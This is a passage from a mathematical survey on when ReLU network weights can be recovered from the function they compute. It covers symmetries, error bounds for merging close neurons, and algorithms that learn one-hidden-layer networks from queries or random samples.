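Despite these symmetries, many architectures have a nonempty open set of identifiable networks, meaning that at least one network is identifiable and stays so under every sufficiently small change to its weights. The theorems differ in which architectures they cover and which other networks they rule out as computing the same function.

Phuong and Lampert proved the first such result in 2020, for networks whose layers never widen from input to output and whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. They compared each network only with networks outside a zero-volume set of exceptional weights. For the same kind of architecture, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* gives conditions on an individual network under which its function determines its weights. According to Grillo and Montúfar, these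 conditions also cover some networks that Phuong and Lampert's theorem does not.

Grigsby and colleagues studied architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. They built networks in which the kinks of adjacent layers all cross, then applied Rolnick and Körding's theorem. Grillo and Montúfar find two weaknesses in this argument. First, like the theorem, it compares a network only with others that meet the same conditions. Second, the construction does not appear to ensure that the crossings are visible in the function, since a later layer may be inactive near them.

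Grillo and Montúfar's own theorem requires only that the input layer and every hidden layer have width two or more, and it rules out all rival networks with the same architecture. The proof constructs a suitable network layer by layer. Within a bounded region of inputs, the first-layer kinks lie side by side without touching, and at least one neuron is on at every input. In the second layer's input space, a single hyperplane passes through the images of all these kinks. Second-layer neurons whose hyperplanes match or nearly match this one have kinks that cross every first-layer kink. Later layers repeat the pattern. Every crossing is visible because no layer switches off completely anywhere in the region.

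Two more steps rule out the rival networks. First, Grillo and Montúfar show that any generic network computing the same function has the same visible kinks, so it also meets the conditions of Rolnick and Körding's theorem, and genericity excludes reversals in the last hidden layer. Second, non-generic networks can compute only a lower-dimensional set of functions, so avoiding those functions still leaves an open set.

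From the second layer on, the neurons in each layer of this proof's networks all have their boundaries near the same hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The result therefore depends heavily on knowing the function exactly.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that nearly every architecture has an open set of identifiable weights. The "most" in the title refers to architectures rather than choices of weights, and the open set could be a tiny part of weight space. Grillo and Montúfar list its volume among the open questions. The theorem also implies that the functional dimension of each such architecture, taken as the highest value any weights achieve, is exactly the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons.

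The theorem excludes layers with a single neuron because such a layer passes on only one number. The kinks of all later neurons then depend on that number alone, so they cannot cross one another in the way the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable weights.

### Networks with no neuron to spare

Hidden symmetries don't always come from surplus neurons, so removing the surplus doesn't guarantee that a network is identifiable. The sliding facing pair is an example with one hidden layer, but it needs an exact coincidence of weights. Grillo and Montúfar prove that in deeper networks the same failure occurs on an open set of parameters.

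Their construction uses two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be outputs of the layer before, which are never negative, and let

p = σ(a₁ + 2a₂ + 1) and q = σ(2a₁ + a₂ + 1)

Suppose that p feeds the first output of the network and q the second, each with weight 1. Now replace p by

p′ = σ(1.2a₁ + 2.1a₂ + 1.1)

Both neurons are always on, so p′ is p + 0.1q. If the first output receives p′ − 0.1q, the function is the same as before. The change isn't a rescaling, because p′ responds to a₁ and a₂ in a different ratio from p. The investigator could mix some of p into q in the same way, so there are two continuous degrees of freedom beyond the trivial symmetries. The function therefore does not determine what p responds to.

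Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that neither neuron is superfluous. The set of functions that these networks compute has two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing one neuron from any hidden layer reduces the dimension of that full set by at least three. Narrower networks of the same depth can therefore compute only a negligible part of these functions, and every neuron is necessary for the rest. The theorem holds for networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, and at least two neurons in every layer, including the input and the output.

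### A sign test for two hidden layers

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a complete account of which weights compute the same function for some networks with two hidden layers. The third layer in the title is the output. The result assumes generic weights and a first hidden layer no wider than the input. The outputs of the first layer then take every combination of non-negative values, so the signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine what its neurons can do.

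Dead and always-on neurons account for two kinds of symmetry. The third arises when the second layer hides a first-layer kink. An example is

σ(σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂) − 1)

This neuron is on only if x₁ is greater than 1. If it is the only neuron in its layer, the kink of σ(x₁) at x₁ = 0 never affects the output, so we can move the kink and adjust the second-layer bias to compensate. For instance, σ(σ(x₁ + 0.5) − 2σ(x₂) − 1.5) is the same function. The kink can lie anywhere up to x₁ = 1.

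When the second layer has only one neuron, the first layer can also change in a discrete way:

σ(σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂) − 1) = σ(σ(x₁ − 2x₂) − 2σ(−x₂) − 1)

At (4, 1) both sides are 1, and at (4, −1) both are 3. On the right side, the second neuron in the first layer faces the other way, and the first neuron's kink has a different direction. If the second layer has two or more neurons and they all hide the same kink, the kink can still move, but its direction is fixed.

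Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that there are no other cases. A generic network of this kind fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias.
- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, and its other weights and its bias are negative.

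They also derive an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two generic networks of this kind compute the same function.

The sign test lets us measure how much of weight space is identifiable, which Grillo and Montúfar's existence theorem leaves open. In a network with two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, the latter's two weights and bias have eight possible sign patterns. One pattern makes the second-layer neuron dead, one makes it always on, and two hide a kink. The other four leave the network identifiable, so if all sign patterns are equally likely, half of these networks are.

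Gegenfurtner and colleagues give upper and lower bounds for the general case, with n₁ neurons in the first hidden layer and n₂ in the second. Counting the sign patterns gives the exact share:

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁ · 2^(−n₂(n₁+1))

The first term is the probability that no second-layer neuron is dead or always on, and the second is the probability that the layer hides a kink. The share is about 85 per cent for two hidden layers of width 5 and 99 per cent for width 10. It falls below 6 per cent if the first hidden layer has two neurons and the second has ten, because each second-layer neuron then has a one-in-four chance of being dead or always on.

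At width 5, Grigsby and colleagues measured 25 per cent for three hidden layers, compared with this 85 per cent for two. Some of that gap may come from their method, which can underestimate the functional dimension but not overestimate it. An extra layer also brings new symmetries, and checking the layers two at a time does not find them all. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which the first and second layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. Whether a third-layer neuron is ever on depends on which values the first two layers can jointly produce, which cannot be seen from the second and third layers alone.

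## How close two neurons must be before one can replace them

One neuron can never exactly reproduce the combined output of two neurons with different kinks, but it can sometimes approximate it with a small error. The size of the error depends on the angle and offset between the kinks, the output weights, and the inputs at which we measure it.

### Output weights of the same sign

Suppose two neurons without biases, σ(u·x) and σ(v·x), have input weights u and v of length 1 that meet at an angle θ, and each coordinate of x independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We judge a replacement by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the old and new outputs. This error does not depend on the number of inputs d, because the two neurons respond only to the part of x in the plane spanned by u and v.

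The calculation needs one standard formula, which Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, also use to compare neurons:

E[σ(u·x)σ(v·x)] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

Here E stands for the average over inputs. At θ = 0 the formula gives ½, the mean square of a single neuron. If we replace σ(v·x) by σ(u·x), multiplying out the square gives a cost of

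1 − cos θ − (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π ≈ θ²/2

For θ = 0.1, which is just under six degrees, this is about 0.005.

Merging the two neurons is much cheaper. If we replace the sum σ(u·x) + σ(v·x) by the single neuron σ((u + v)·x), the cost is

(θ − sin θ)/π ≈ θ³/(6π)

For θ = 0.1, the mean squared error is about 0.00005. The sum has a mean square of about 2, so the typical error is 0.5 per cent of the typical output.

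The merged neuron is so accurate because it is exact for most inputs. Where both original neurons are on, their outputs add up to (u + v)·x, which is also the merged neuron's output. Where both are off, the merged neuron is off too. Its output differs from their sum only in the thin wedges between the two kinks, where one neuron is on and the other is off. These wedges contain a fraction θ/π of the inputs, about 3 per cent for θ = 0.1, and the mean squared error within them is about θ²/6, so the mean squared error over all inputs is about θ³/(6π). In contrast, replacing one neuron with the other changes the output by (u − v)·x wherever both are on, which is nearly half of all inputs.

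This accuracy depends on giving the merged neuron the right input weights. For 3σ(u·x) + σ(v·x), these give σ((3u + v)·x), with a loss of about 0.0001 at θ = 0.1. Averaging the input weights and adding the output weights instead gives 4σ(½(u + v)·x), which puts too much weight on v. Its output is wrong by (u − v)·x wherever both original neurons are on, and the loss goes back up to 0.005.

Parallel kinks with a small offset δ behave in the same way. Replacing σ(x) by σ(x − δ) gives a mean squared error of about δ²/2. Merging σ(x) + σ(x − δ) into 2σ(x − δ/2) changes the output only between the kinks, where the error is a triangle of width δ and height δ/2. For δ = 0.1, the mean squared error of the merge is about 0.00003.

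### Output weights of opposite sign

If the neurons σ(u·x) and σ(v·x) have output weights s and −s, replacing σ(v·x) with σ(u·x) makes their contributions cancel. The resulting mean squared error is about s²θ²/2, where θ is the angle between u and v. At θ = 0.1, the error is 0.005 for s = 1 but 0.5 for s = 10. If s = 1/θ, the error stays near ½ however small the angle becomes.

To see what such a pair computes, take

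(1/θ)[σ(x₁ + θx₂) − σ(x₁)]

The output is 0 where both neurons are off, and x₂ where both are on, because x₁ cancels. As θ shrinks, the wedges between the kinks disappear, and the pair tends to a function that equals x₂ for positive x₁ and 0 for negative x₁. This limit is a gated linear unit, a linear function (here x₂) that a gate (here the shared kink) switches on or off. The mean squared difference between the pair and this limit is 0.02 at θ = 0.1 and keeps falling in proportion to θ.

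Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, derive the limit for pairs in general. They write the two input weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and the output weights as c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε goes to zero with the other quantities fixed, the pair tends to

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. For ReLU, σ′ is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. The first term is an ordinary neuron whose output weight is the sum of the original two. The second is the gated linear unit, and it arises because the difference of two nearly equal functions, divided by the small distance between them, approximates a derivative. If we treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, the formula also covers the pair n[σ(t + 1/n) − σ(t)] from the introduction, whose gated function is the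 constant 1.

The ReLU gate opens at once instead of gradually, as it would with a smooth activation function, so the limit of our example jumps from 0 to x₂ at x₁ = 0. Martinet and Bungert proved that such jumps are the only obstacle to merging neurons in the limit.

No single neuron approximates this function well. Its mean square is 0.5, and the best single neuron without a bias still leaves an error of 0.33. Two neurons that share the boundary x₁ = 0 and are active on opposite sides of it do not reduce the error. Their outputs do not depend on x₂, which is positive as often as it is negative, so their best output weights are zero.

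Two neurons whose output weights have opposite signs can still be merged with little error if one weight is clearly larger in magnitude than the other. At θ = 0.1, merging 2σ(u·x) − σ(v·x) into σ((2u − v)·x) gives a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error becomes significant as the weights approach balance. For 10σ(u·x) − 9σ(v·x), the vector 10u − 9v lies 41 degrees away from u, so the merged neuron is not close to either of the neurons it replaces. The mean squared error is then 0.15, while the mean square of the function is 0.94.

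Martinelli and colleagues merged cancelling pairs that they had found in trained networks. To find the smaller network from which such a pair might have grown, they averaged the pair's input weights and added its output weights. This keeps cσ(w·x) and drops the gated term. They then trained the merged network further and report that the procedure doesn't always lead back to the original pair.

### Merging a whole cluster

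With more than two neurons, and with biases, we need a definition of closeness that covers angle and offset together. Chen, Klivans and Meka first write every neuron as σ(w·x − b) or −σ(w·x − b), absorbing the size of the output weight into w and b. For example, −10σ(x₁) becomes −σ(10x₁). They call two neurons with weights w and w′ and biases b and b′ (Δ, α)-close if

|sin ∠(w, w′)| ≤ Δ and ‖bw′ − b′w‖ ≤ α‖w‖‖w′‖

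where ∠(w, w′) is the angle between the weight vectors. Δ therefore limits the angle between the kinks. Because the sine is also zero at 180 degrees, neurons that face opposite ways can be close.

Dividing the other condition by ‖w‖‖w′‖ and working out the length of the vector on the left shows that α limits the distance between two points, the point on each kink that is nearest to the origin. For parallel kinks this distance is the offset between them, so the neurons σ(x) and σ(x + 0.01) are (0, 0.01)-close. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number changes neither condition, so closeness depends only on the kinks and not on how strongly the neurons affect the output.

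The merging lemma concerns a cluster of k neurons, with sum F, that are all (Δ, α)-close to a reference neuron with weights w* and bias b*. Chen and colleagues prove that two coefficients a⁺ and a⁻ exist for which the mean squared error of

a⁺σ(w*·x − b*) + a⁻σ(−w*·x + b*)

as a replacement for F is at most a constant times

k²(Δ^(2/5) + α²)‖w*‖²

So two neurons can stand in for the whole cluster. They share the reference neuron's kink and face opposite ways.

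The replacement needs two neurons because a cluster, like a facing pair, can have nonzero slope on both sides of its kinks. For example, σ(x) + σ(x + 0.01) + σ(−x) has slope 2 on the right and −1 on the left. Chen and colleagues show that if Δ is below about 0.7, neurons that are all close to one another split into two groups that face opposite ways. Each group then merges into one neuron. In the example, the replacement is 2σ(x) + σ(−x), which is off by at most 0.01.

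The coefficients come from splitting every weight vector into a part along w* and a part perpendicular to it. Merging a group adds up the parallel parts, each with its neuron's sign, and drops the perpendicular parts. Each perpendicular part is at most Δ times as long as the vector it comes from, so dropping it causes little error if the vectors are short. In a cancelling pair, the vectors are long and their parallel parts cancel, leaving the difference between the perpendicular parts, which is the gated linear unit.

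Bounded weights enter the lemma through the factor ‖w*‖², which represents the size of the neurons, output weights included, because the proof assumes that no neuron in the cluster extends further along w* than w* itself. Chen and colleagues state this assumption in their lemma for merging two neurons but not in their lemma for k, which also needs it. Without it, we could make the bound arbitrarily small by shrinking w* and increasing the coefficients to compensate. For a cancelling pair with output weights ±1/θ, ‖w*‖² is about 1/θ², so the bound grows as the angle shrinks and the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

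The bound is also far from tight. To bring Δ^(2/5) down to 0.01, Δ must be 0.00001. A short argument does better. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. Moving one neuron of the cluster onto the reference kink, with its length along w* unchanged, therefore shifts its output by a root mean square of at most (Δ + α)‖w‖. Adding this up over the cluster gives

mean squared error ≤ (Δ + α)² (Σ‖w_i‖)²

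so the power of Δ can be 2 instead of 2/5. With the reference halfway between the two neurons of the cancelling pair, Δ is about θ/2 and the weights add up to 2/θ. The bound is then 1 and the true error about ½. What has to be small is therefore the product of closeness and total weight.

A cluster may also have no visible kink. For example, the neurons in σ(x) − σ(0.01 − x) face opposite ways, and their sum has slope 1 on both sides of the cluster and differs from x by at most 0.01. Chen and colleagues construct the reference neuron from the jump in the gradient across the cluster, but here there is hardly any jump, so they need a separate lemma. They prove that such a cluster is close to a linear function, again with an error that depends on the number and size of the neurons as well as on Δ and α.

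### Deciding which neurons belong together

A threshold for closeness doesn't by itself divide a network's neurons into clusters. If the threshold is 0.1 radians and ten neurons have directions spaced 0.09 radians apart along an arc, each neuron is within the threshold of its neighbours, but the first and last are 0.81 radians apart.

Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe a second difficulty, which arises when a learner has to locate the clusters from data. Suppose the learner merges all neurons less than γ apart, leaving clusters at least γ apart. To distinguish these clusters, the learner must know certain averages of the function to an accuracy much finer than γ, but merging changes those averages by more than the required accuracy. Making γ smaller does not help, because the required accuracy becomes finer too.

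One way to handle nearly coinciding neurons is to look for a gap in the distances between them. A neuron can safely be learned together with its neighbours if every other neuron is either further from it than γ or much closer than γ. How much closer depends on the number of neurons, the number of inputs, and a bound R on the sum of the absolute output weights. The threshold for "close" contains a factor 1/R², so the neighbours must be closer when R is larger. A gap always exists at some scale, but that scale may be tiny because the distances between neurons can form a sequence in which each is far smaller than the one before.

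The gap also determines how the algorithm handles cancelling pairs. If the output weights in a close group nearly sum to zero, the algorithm treats the whole group as the zero function. This is safe because the distance is chosen after the weights are bounded, and is small enough that sθ is small for every close pair with weights ±s. Without that bound, a pair could have weights ±1/θ, and treating it as zero would be a serious mistake.

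### Distant weights, nearly equal functions

When one neuron can do the work of two, the other is free to do something else. Compare the networks

σ(x₁ + 0.01x₂) + σ(x₁ − 0.01x₂) and 2σ(x₁) + 0.01σ(x₂)

For inputs between −1 and 1, the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.02. The input weight vectors of both neurons in the first network point almost exactly along x₁, but one in the second points along x₂. Both networks are identifiable, so in every equivalent rewriting of the second, at least one input weight differs from its counterpart in the first by at least 1.

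This is a failure of inverse stability, the property that nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights. Unlike the example of Berner and colleagues in the introduction, it involves no large weights. The failure disappears if the distance between functions compares slopes as well as values. In the wedge between the first network's kinks, only one of its neurons is on, so the network's slope in the x₁ direction is 1, while the second network's slope is 0 or 2. The error from merging is therefore never small by this measure, however thin the wedge is.

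Comparing slopes is still not enough on its own, as Berner and colleagues show with four counterexamples for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In one, a neuron has input weights (r, 0) and output weight 0, so it computes the zero function. Its slope differs by only 1/k from that of (1/k)σ(x₂), but any neuron that computes (1/k)σ(x₂) has 0 as its first input weight, so its weights are at least r away. Another counterexample is the exact version of the comparison above, with σ(x₁) + σ(x₁) and 2σ(x₁) + (1/k)σ(x₂). The two kinks coincide, leaving no wedge between them, so the slopes differ by only 1/k.

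The other two examples involve neurons that face opposite ways. Six neurons can form three facing pairs whose linear terms add up to zero, so that the network computes the zero function. Adding a small kink, (1/k)σ(x₁), uses one of the six neurons, and the remaining five cannot form three pairs that cancel. The weights must therefore change by a fixed amount, however large k is. In the last example, three neurons reverse direction together, as in the hidden symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, but their linear terms add up to 3x₃ instead of zero. The slopes of the two networks' functions differ by 3, while their weights differ by at least k, which can be arbitrarily large.

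Each restriction in Berner and colleagues' stability theorem removes some of these cases. Every neuron must be balanced, with input and output weights of equal size, so a neuron with output weight 0 must have zero input weights too. The ban on shared directions excludes duplicates. The last two input weights of every neuron must be positive, which rules out opposite directions both within one network and between the two networks being compared.

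The following argument shows roughly why this is enough. If the gradients of two functions differ by at most η everywhere, the jumps in their gradients at any kink differ by at most 2η. So every kink with a jump larger than 2η must appear in both functions, and since each kink belongs to just one neuron, we can match the neurons that produce these kinks. Any unmatched neuron has a jump of at most 2η. This jump is the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, which are equal because the neuron is balanced, so each is at most about √(2η). This gives the exponent ½ in the theorem.

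The first two restrictions exclude no functions, because rescaling neurons and merging duplicates doesn't change the function, but the third excludes some. To represent those as well, Berner and colleagues attach two constant inputs, 1 and −1, to every data point and allow one extra neuron. The positive weights on these two inputs together act as a bias of either sign. For instance, the input weights (1, 2, 1) turn x into x + 2 − 1 = x + 1.

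This repair suits their purpose of showing that a local minimum of the training error in weight space is also a local minimum among functions. It is less useful for identification. The weights (1, 3, 2) also give x + 1, so the network's outputs on real data cannot distinguish them from (1, 2, 1). The theorem's distance separates them only because it also compares the functions at inputs where the two constants take other values. Even without the constant inputs, using the guarantee would require accurate slopes in every wedge. If two kinks meet at an angle of 0.001, only about one Gaussian input in 3,000 falls between them.

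### The same merger on different inputs

The general error bound, (Δ + α)²(Σ‖w_i‖)², holds for any input distribution whose mean square is at most 1 in every direction, whether or not it is Gaussian. But the much smaller error, θ³/(6π), depends on few inputs falling into the wedges, and this condition can easily fail.

Two neurons have unit weights at an angle of 0.1 radians, and their kinks lie just on either side of the x₂ axis, so the merged neuron's kink is the axis itself. At the input (0, 1), one neuron returns 0.05 and the other returns 0, but the merged neuron returns 0, losing the pair's entire output. If all the inputs cluster around this point, the mean squared error is about 0.0025, which is small in absolute terms but nearly fifty times the Gaussian figure.

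Merging two neurons causes less error when their kinks are far from the data. For two parallel kinks with a small offset, the error is proportional to the density of inputs near them. Under a Gaussian distribution, both the density and the error are ninety times lower three standard deviations from the mean than at the mean.

One neuron can replace two that are far apart if the outputs only have to match on a finite set of inputs. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) groups neurons by activation pattern, meaning the set of data points at which they are on. Each neuron in a group acts on the data as a linear function, so neurons in the same group whose output weights have the same sign can be added together without changing any output on the data.

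Suppose the data are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). The neurons σ(x₁ + x₂) and σ(x₁ − x₂) have perpendicular weight vectors, but both are active at the first two points and inactive at the third. Their sum is 6, 6 and 0 at the three points, and 2σ(x₁) gives the same values, so that single neuron can replace them on the data. At (0, 1), which is not in the data, the original two sum to 1 but the single neuron returns 0.

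Whether two neurons can merge also depends on the signs of their output weights. The difference σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) is 2, −2 and 0 on the same data. No single neuron can produce both positive and negative outputs, so these two cannot merge. On these three points, they compute the gated linear function that equals 2x₂ where x₁ is positive, using ordinary output weights of 1 and −1. Wang and colleagues therefore keep up to two neurons for each activation pattern, one for each sign.

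Large weights and a narrow range of inputs can combine to make a merger look safe when it isn't. Chen, Klivans and Meka give an example with three close neurons on a single input, which for a width of 0.01 is

σ(x) + σ(x − 0.01) − σ(2x − 0.01)

The sum of the three neurons is a triangular bump of height 0.005 between 0 and 0.01, and zero everywhere else. Multiplying it by 1,000 raises the height to 5. Only about 0.4 per cent of Gaussian inputs fall between 0 and 0.01, so removing all three neurons gives a mean squared error of just 0.03. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the error is more than 8.

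## Algorithms that provably learn the function despite close neurons

Merging close neurons changes the function little when their weights are bounded, but the calculation assumes that we know the neurons. A learner sees only the network's outputs and must find a network with the clusters merged. Algorithms can provably do this with either queries or random samples, though those using random samples have so far required far more computation.

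### Searching along a random line

Chen, Klivans and Meka write the unknown network as F(x) = Σ s_i σ(w_i·x − b_i), with k neurons, each s_i equal to 1 or −1, no weight vector longer than R and no bias larger than B. Their algorithm queries F and returns a network with one hidden layer whose mean squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most ε. The algorithm fails with probability at most p, and its running time and number of queries are polynomial in the input dimension d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/p). The guarantee holds regardless of the angles between neurons. No earlier polynomial-time result covered arbitrary networks with one hidden layer.

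The search takes place on a random straight line x₀ + tv, where x₀ is a Gaussian point and v is a random direction. Neuron i switches where w_i·(x₀ + tv) = b_i, so the line crosses its kink once, at

t_i = (b_i − w_i·x₀) / (w_i·v)

Between crossings, F has a linear formula g·x + c. At each crossing, the formula changes by the contribution of one neuron.

The algorithm cuts a long stretch of the line into short intervals of equal length and works out the formula at the midpoint of each. To find the gradient g, it queries the midpoint and d points very close to it in random directions. Each difference in output, divided by the distance, gives the slope in one direction, and d slopes determine g. The constant is then c = F(x) − g·x. (The published pseudocode stops one step short of this. It extends the formula back along the line to x₀, which gives g·x₀ + c, so one must still subtract g·x₀.)

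The line (t, 0.5), chosen for easy arithmetic, crosses the first kink of the introduction's network, 2σ(x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), at t = 0 and the second at t = 0.5. The network's three formulas along the line are 0, then 2x₁, then x₁ − x₂ + 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2x₁, so one neuron is σ(2x₁). Subtracting the third from the second gives x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the other is σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). These are the original neurons, with the size of each output weight absorbed into the input weights.

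The algorithm cannot determine which intervals lie on either side of a single kink, so it subtracts every pair of formulas, in both orders. Some of the resulting candidates correspond to no neuron. For example, σ(x₁ − x₂ + 1) comes from the first and third formulas. The algorithm then queries F at random Gaussian inputs and uses ordinary linear regression to fit the outputs with a weighted sum of the candidates, plus a linear term and a constant. Spurious candidates do no harm because the regression can give them zero weight.

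Now let the network be σ(x₁ + 0.01x₂) + σ(x₁ − 0.01x₂). The same line crosses its kinks at t = −0.005 and t = 0.005. If the nearest midpoints are at −0.05 and 0.05, the search finds the formulas 0 and 2x₁ and misses the wedge between the kinks. It lists only the merged neuron, σ(2x₁), whose mean squared error is less than a millionth.

The line might cross the kinks of two very different neurons at almost the same point, and the search would then wrongly merge them. Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that this is unlikely on a random line. If two neurons are further apart than a threshold Δ, their crossings are very probably at least a distance proportional to Δ/(k⁴√d) apart. The search uses intervals shorter than this, so it keeps such neurons separate and merges only close ones.

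The merged neuron might also be a poor substitute for its cluster. To avoid this, the algorithm relies on the merging lemma from the previous section. It obtains the lemma's two replacement neurons by subtracting the formulas on either side of the cluster, in both orders. The regression's linear term handles clusters with hardly any jump. If the line meets a neuron's kink only far outside the searched stretch, the neuron's weight vector is so short that the neuron is nearly constant.

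A polynomial-time algorithm can still be very slow. In the pseudocode, reducing the root mean square error tenfold requires intervals about 30,000 times shorter. The list of candidates contains every pair of intervals, so it grows at least a billionfold.

The learned network can therefore have far more neurons than the original, and they need not point in the same directions as the original neurons. In the example, the candidates include both σ(2x₁) and σ(−2x₁). These differ only by a linear term, so the regression can use either one, and nothing in the procedure favours the original direction.

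The method also needs accurate outputs. If the nearby queries are 0.001 away and each output has an error of 0.01, the estimated slopes can be wrong by 10 or more. Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that adding noise to the responses might provably protect a network, but they don't prove it.

### A bump that binary search misses

Earlier methods for extracting networks used binary search to find kinks without checking every interval. For example, the slopes of σ(x − 0.3) at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, so its kink must lie between 0 and 1. The slope at 0.5 is also 1, so the kink lies between 0 and 0.5. Halving the interval from −1 to 1 twenty times locates the kink to within about two millionths.

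Chen, Klivans and Meka show how it fails with the three-neuron bump from the previous section, now at an arbitrary position a and with width δ:

σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − δ) − σ(2x − 2a − δ)

The function has slope 1 in the first half of the interval from a to a + δ and slope −1 in the second half. It is zero everywhere else.

With a = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the slopes at −1, 0 and 1 are all zero, which gives binary search no basis for choosing a half. The search fails because separate pieces of the function have the same slope. The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors s_i·w_i over the neurons active there, and different sets of neurons can have the same sum. This happens easily when a network has more neurons than input dimensions.

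No other search does much better. Suppose the learner knows that the bump occupies one of 1/δ adjoining slots between 0 and 1. A query that misses the bump returns zero and rules out only the slot it falls in. With δ = 0.01 there are 100 slots, and fifty queries that all return zero leave fifty possibilities. Using earlier answers to choose the next query doesn't help, because every answer is zero until a query hits the bump. Finding the bump therefore takes a number of queries proportional to 1/δ.

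The learner can ignore a small enough bump. Near the middle of a Gaussian distribution, a bump of width δ has a mean square of about δ³/30. If the permitted mean squared error is one in a million, only bumps wider than about 0.03 matter, and finding one takes roughly thirty queries per unit of length. For a permitted error ε, the number of queries grows only like ε^(−1/3), but the bump rules out the logarithmic dependence on 1/ε that choosing inputs allows in some other learning problems.

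It also explains why the guarantee has to depend on the size of the weights. Multiplying the bump by δ^(−3/2) keeps its mean square at about 0.03 however narrow it is. At a width of 0.0001, this factor is a million and the search takes about 10,000 queries per unit of length. A bound on the typical size of the output therefore cannot replace R and B in the guarantee.

The same construction limits learning from random samples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, consider σ(u·x) + σ(v·x) − σ((u + v)·x), the difference between two neurons and their merger. It is non-zero only when exactly one of the first two neurons is on. If u and v have length 1 and meet at an angle of 0.0001, only about one Gaussian input in 30,000 gives a non-zero output. No fixed number of samples can guarantee an error that is small relative to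 the function's size, so Diakonikolas and Kane require a bound on the sum of the absolute output weights and measure the error against that.

### What random samples reveal

A learner given random samples cannot choose inputs just on either side of a kink. Chen, Dou and colleagues gave the first algorithm for this setting that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of neurons k without further assumptions on the weights. Their networks have the form Σ λ_i σ(u_i·x), with unit vectors u_i, output weights λ_i of either sign, and no biases. The inputs x are Gaussian.

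The learner can estimate the average of the output multiplied by any polynomial in the inputs. For each pair of inputs x_i and x_j, take the average of f(x)·x_i·x_j, and subtract the average of f(x) if i = j. For a single neuron σ(u·x), these numbers form the matrix 0.4uuᵀ, in which each entry is 0.4 times the product of two coordinates of u. For a whole network, they form

0.4 · Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ

If the output weights are positive, this matrix is non-zero in exactly the directions that some neuron responds to. But it doesn't identify the neurons. For example, the networks σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and σ((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + σ((x₁ − x₂)/√2) have the same matrix, although their neurons point in different directions.

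Polynomials of higher degree distinguish the two networks. Polynomials of degree ℓ give a moment tensor, which is like a matrix but has ℓ indices instead of two. For even ℓ, this tensor determines Σ λ_i (u_i·z)^ℓ for any direction z. With ℓ = 4 and z = (1, 0), the sum is 1 for the first network and ½ for the second. For odd ℓ above 1, the corresponding averages are all zero. An even power of u·z is the same for u and −u, so the tensors give the position of each kink but not the side on which the neuron is active.

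Earlier methods decompose such a tensor into its terms and read off the directions, which works if the directions are well separated. For two neurons with output weight 1 and an angle of 0.01 between them, the matrix has an eigenvalue of about 0.8 along their common direction and 0.00002 along the direction in which they differ. Random error in the averages shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting the smaller eigenvalue takes billions of samples. Merging the pair first doesn't help, for the reason given in the previous section.

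Output weights of opposite sign cause a different difficulty. Consider

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − σ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

Its matrix is zero because the contributions of the first two neurons cancel those of the last two, which cannot happen when all output weights are positive. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models*, note that even the positive-weight case had until recently been open for three neurons. Their algorithm for that case takes time polynomial in d/ε, plus (k/ε)^(O(log² k)).

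Chen, Dou and colleagues handle cancellation by combining several tensors. They choose one random direction z and use it to reduce each tensor of even order ℓ to a matrix:

M_ℓ = Σ λ_i (u_i·z)^(ℓ−2) u_i u_iᵀ

Each neuron now has a position u_i·z on a line, and increasing ℓ changes the neurons' relative weights according to these positions. In the four-neuron example, z = (1, 0) gives the positions 1, 0, 0.71 and 0.71. M₂ is zero, but M₄ has ½ and −½ on its diagonal, so it reveals both relevant directions. For general networks, Chen, Dou and colleagues prove that the matrices up to order 2k + 2 together contain enough information.

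### Choosing a scale for each cluster

The positions also help find clusters. With good probability, two neurons have nearby positions only if their kinks are close, up to factors that depend on d and k. The learner doesn't have access to the positions, but the proof can use them to show that a suitable scale exists.

A scale γ suits a neuron if no other neuron lies at a distance between roughly γᵏ and γ from it, which is the kind of gap described in the previous section. The lower limit is roughly γᵏ because the learner isolates one cluster by combining up to k matrices, which can magnify errors by a factor of about 1/γᵏ. The neurons in a cluster must be close enough that the error from merging them stays small after this magnification.

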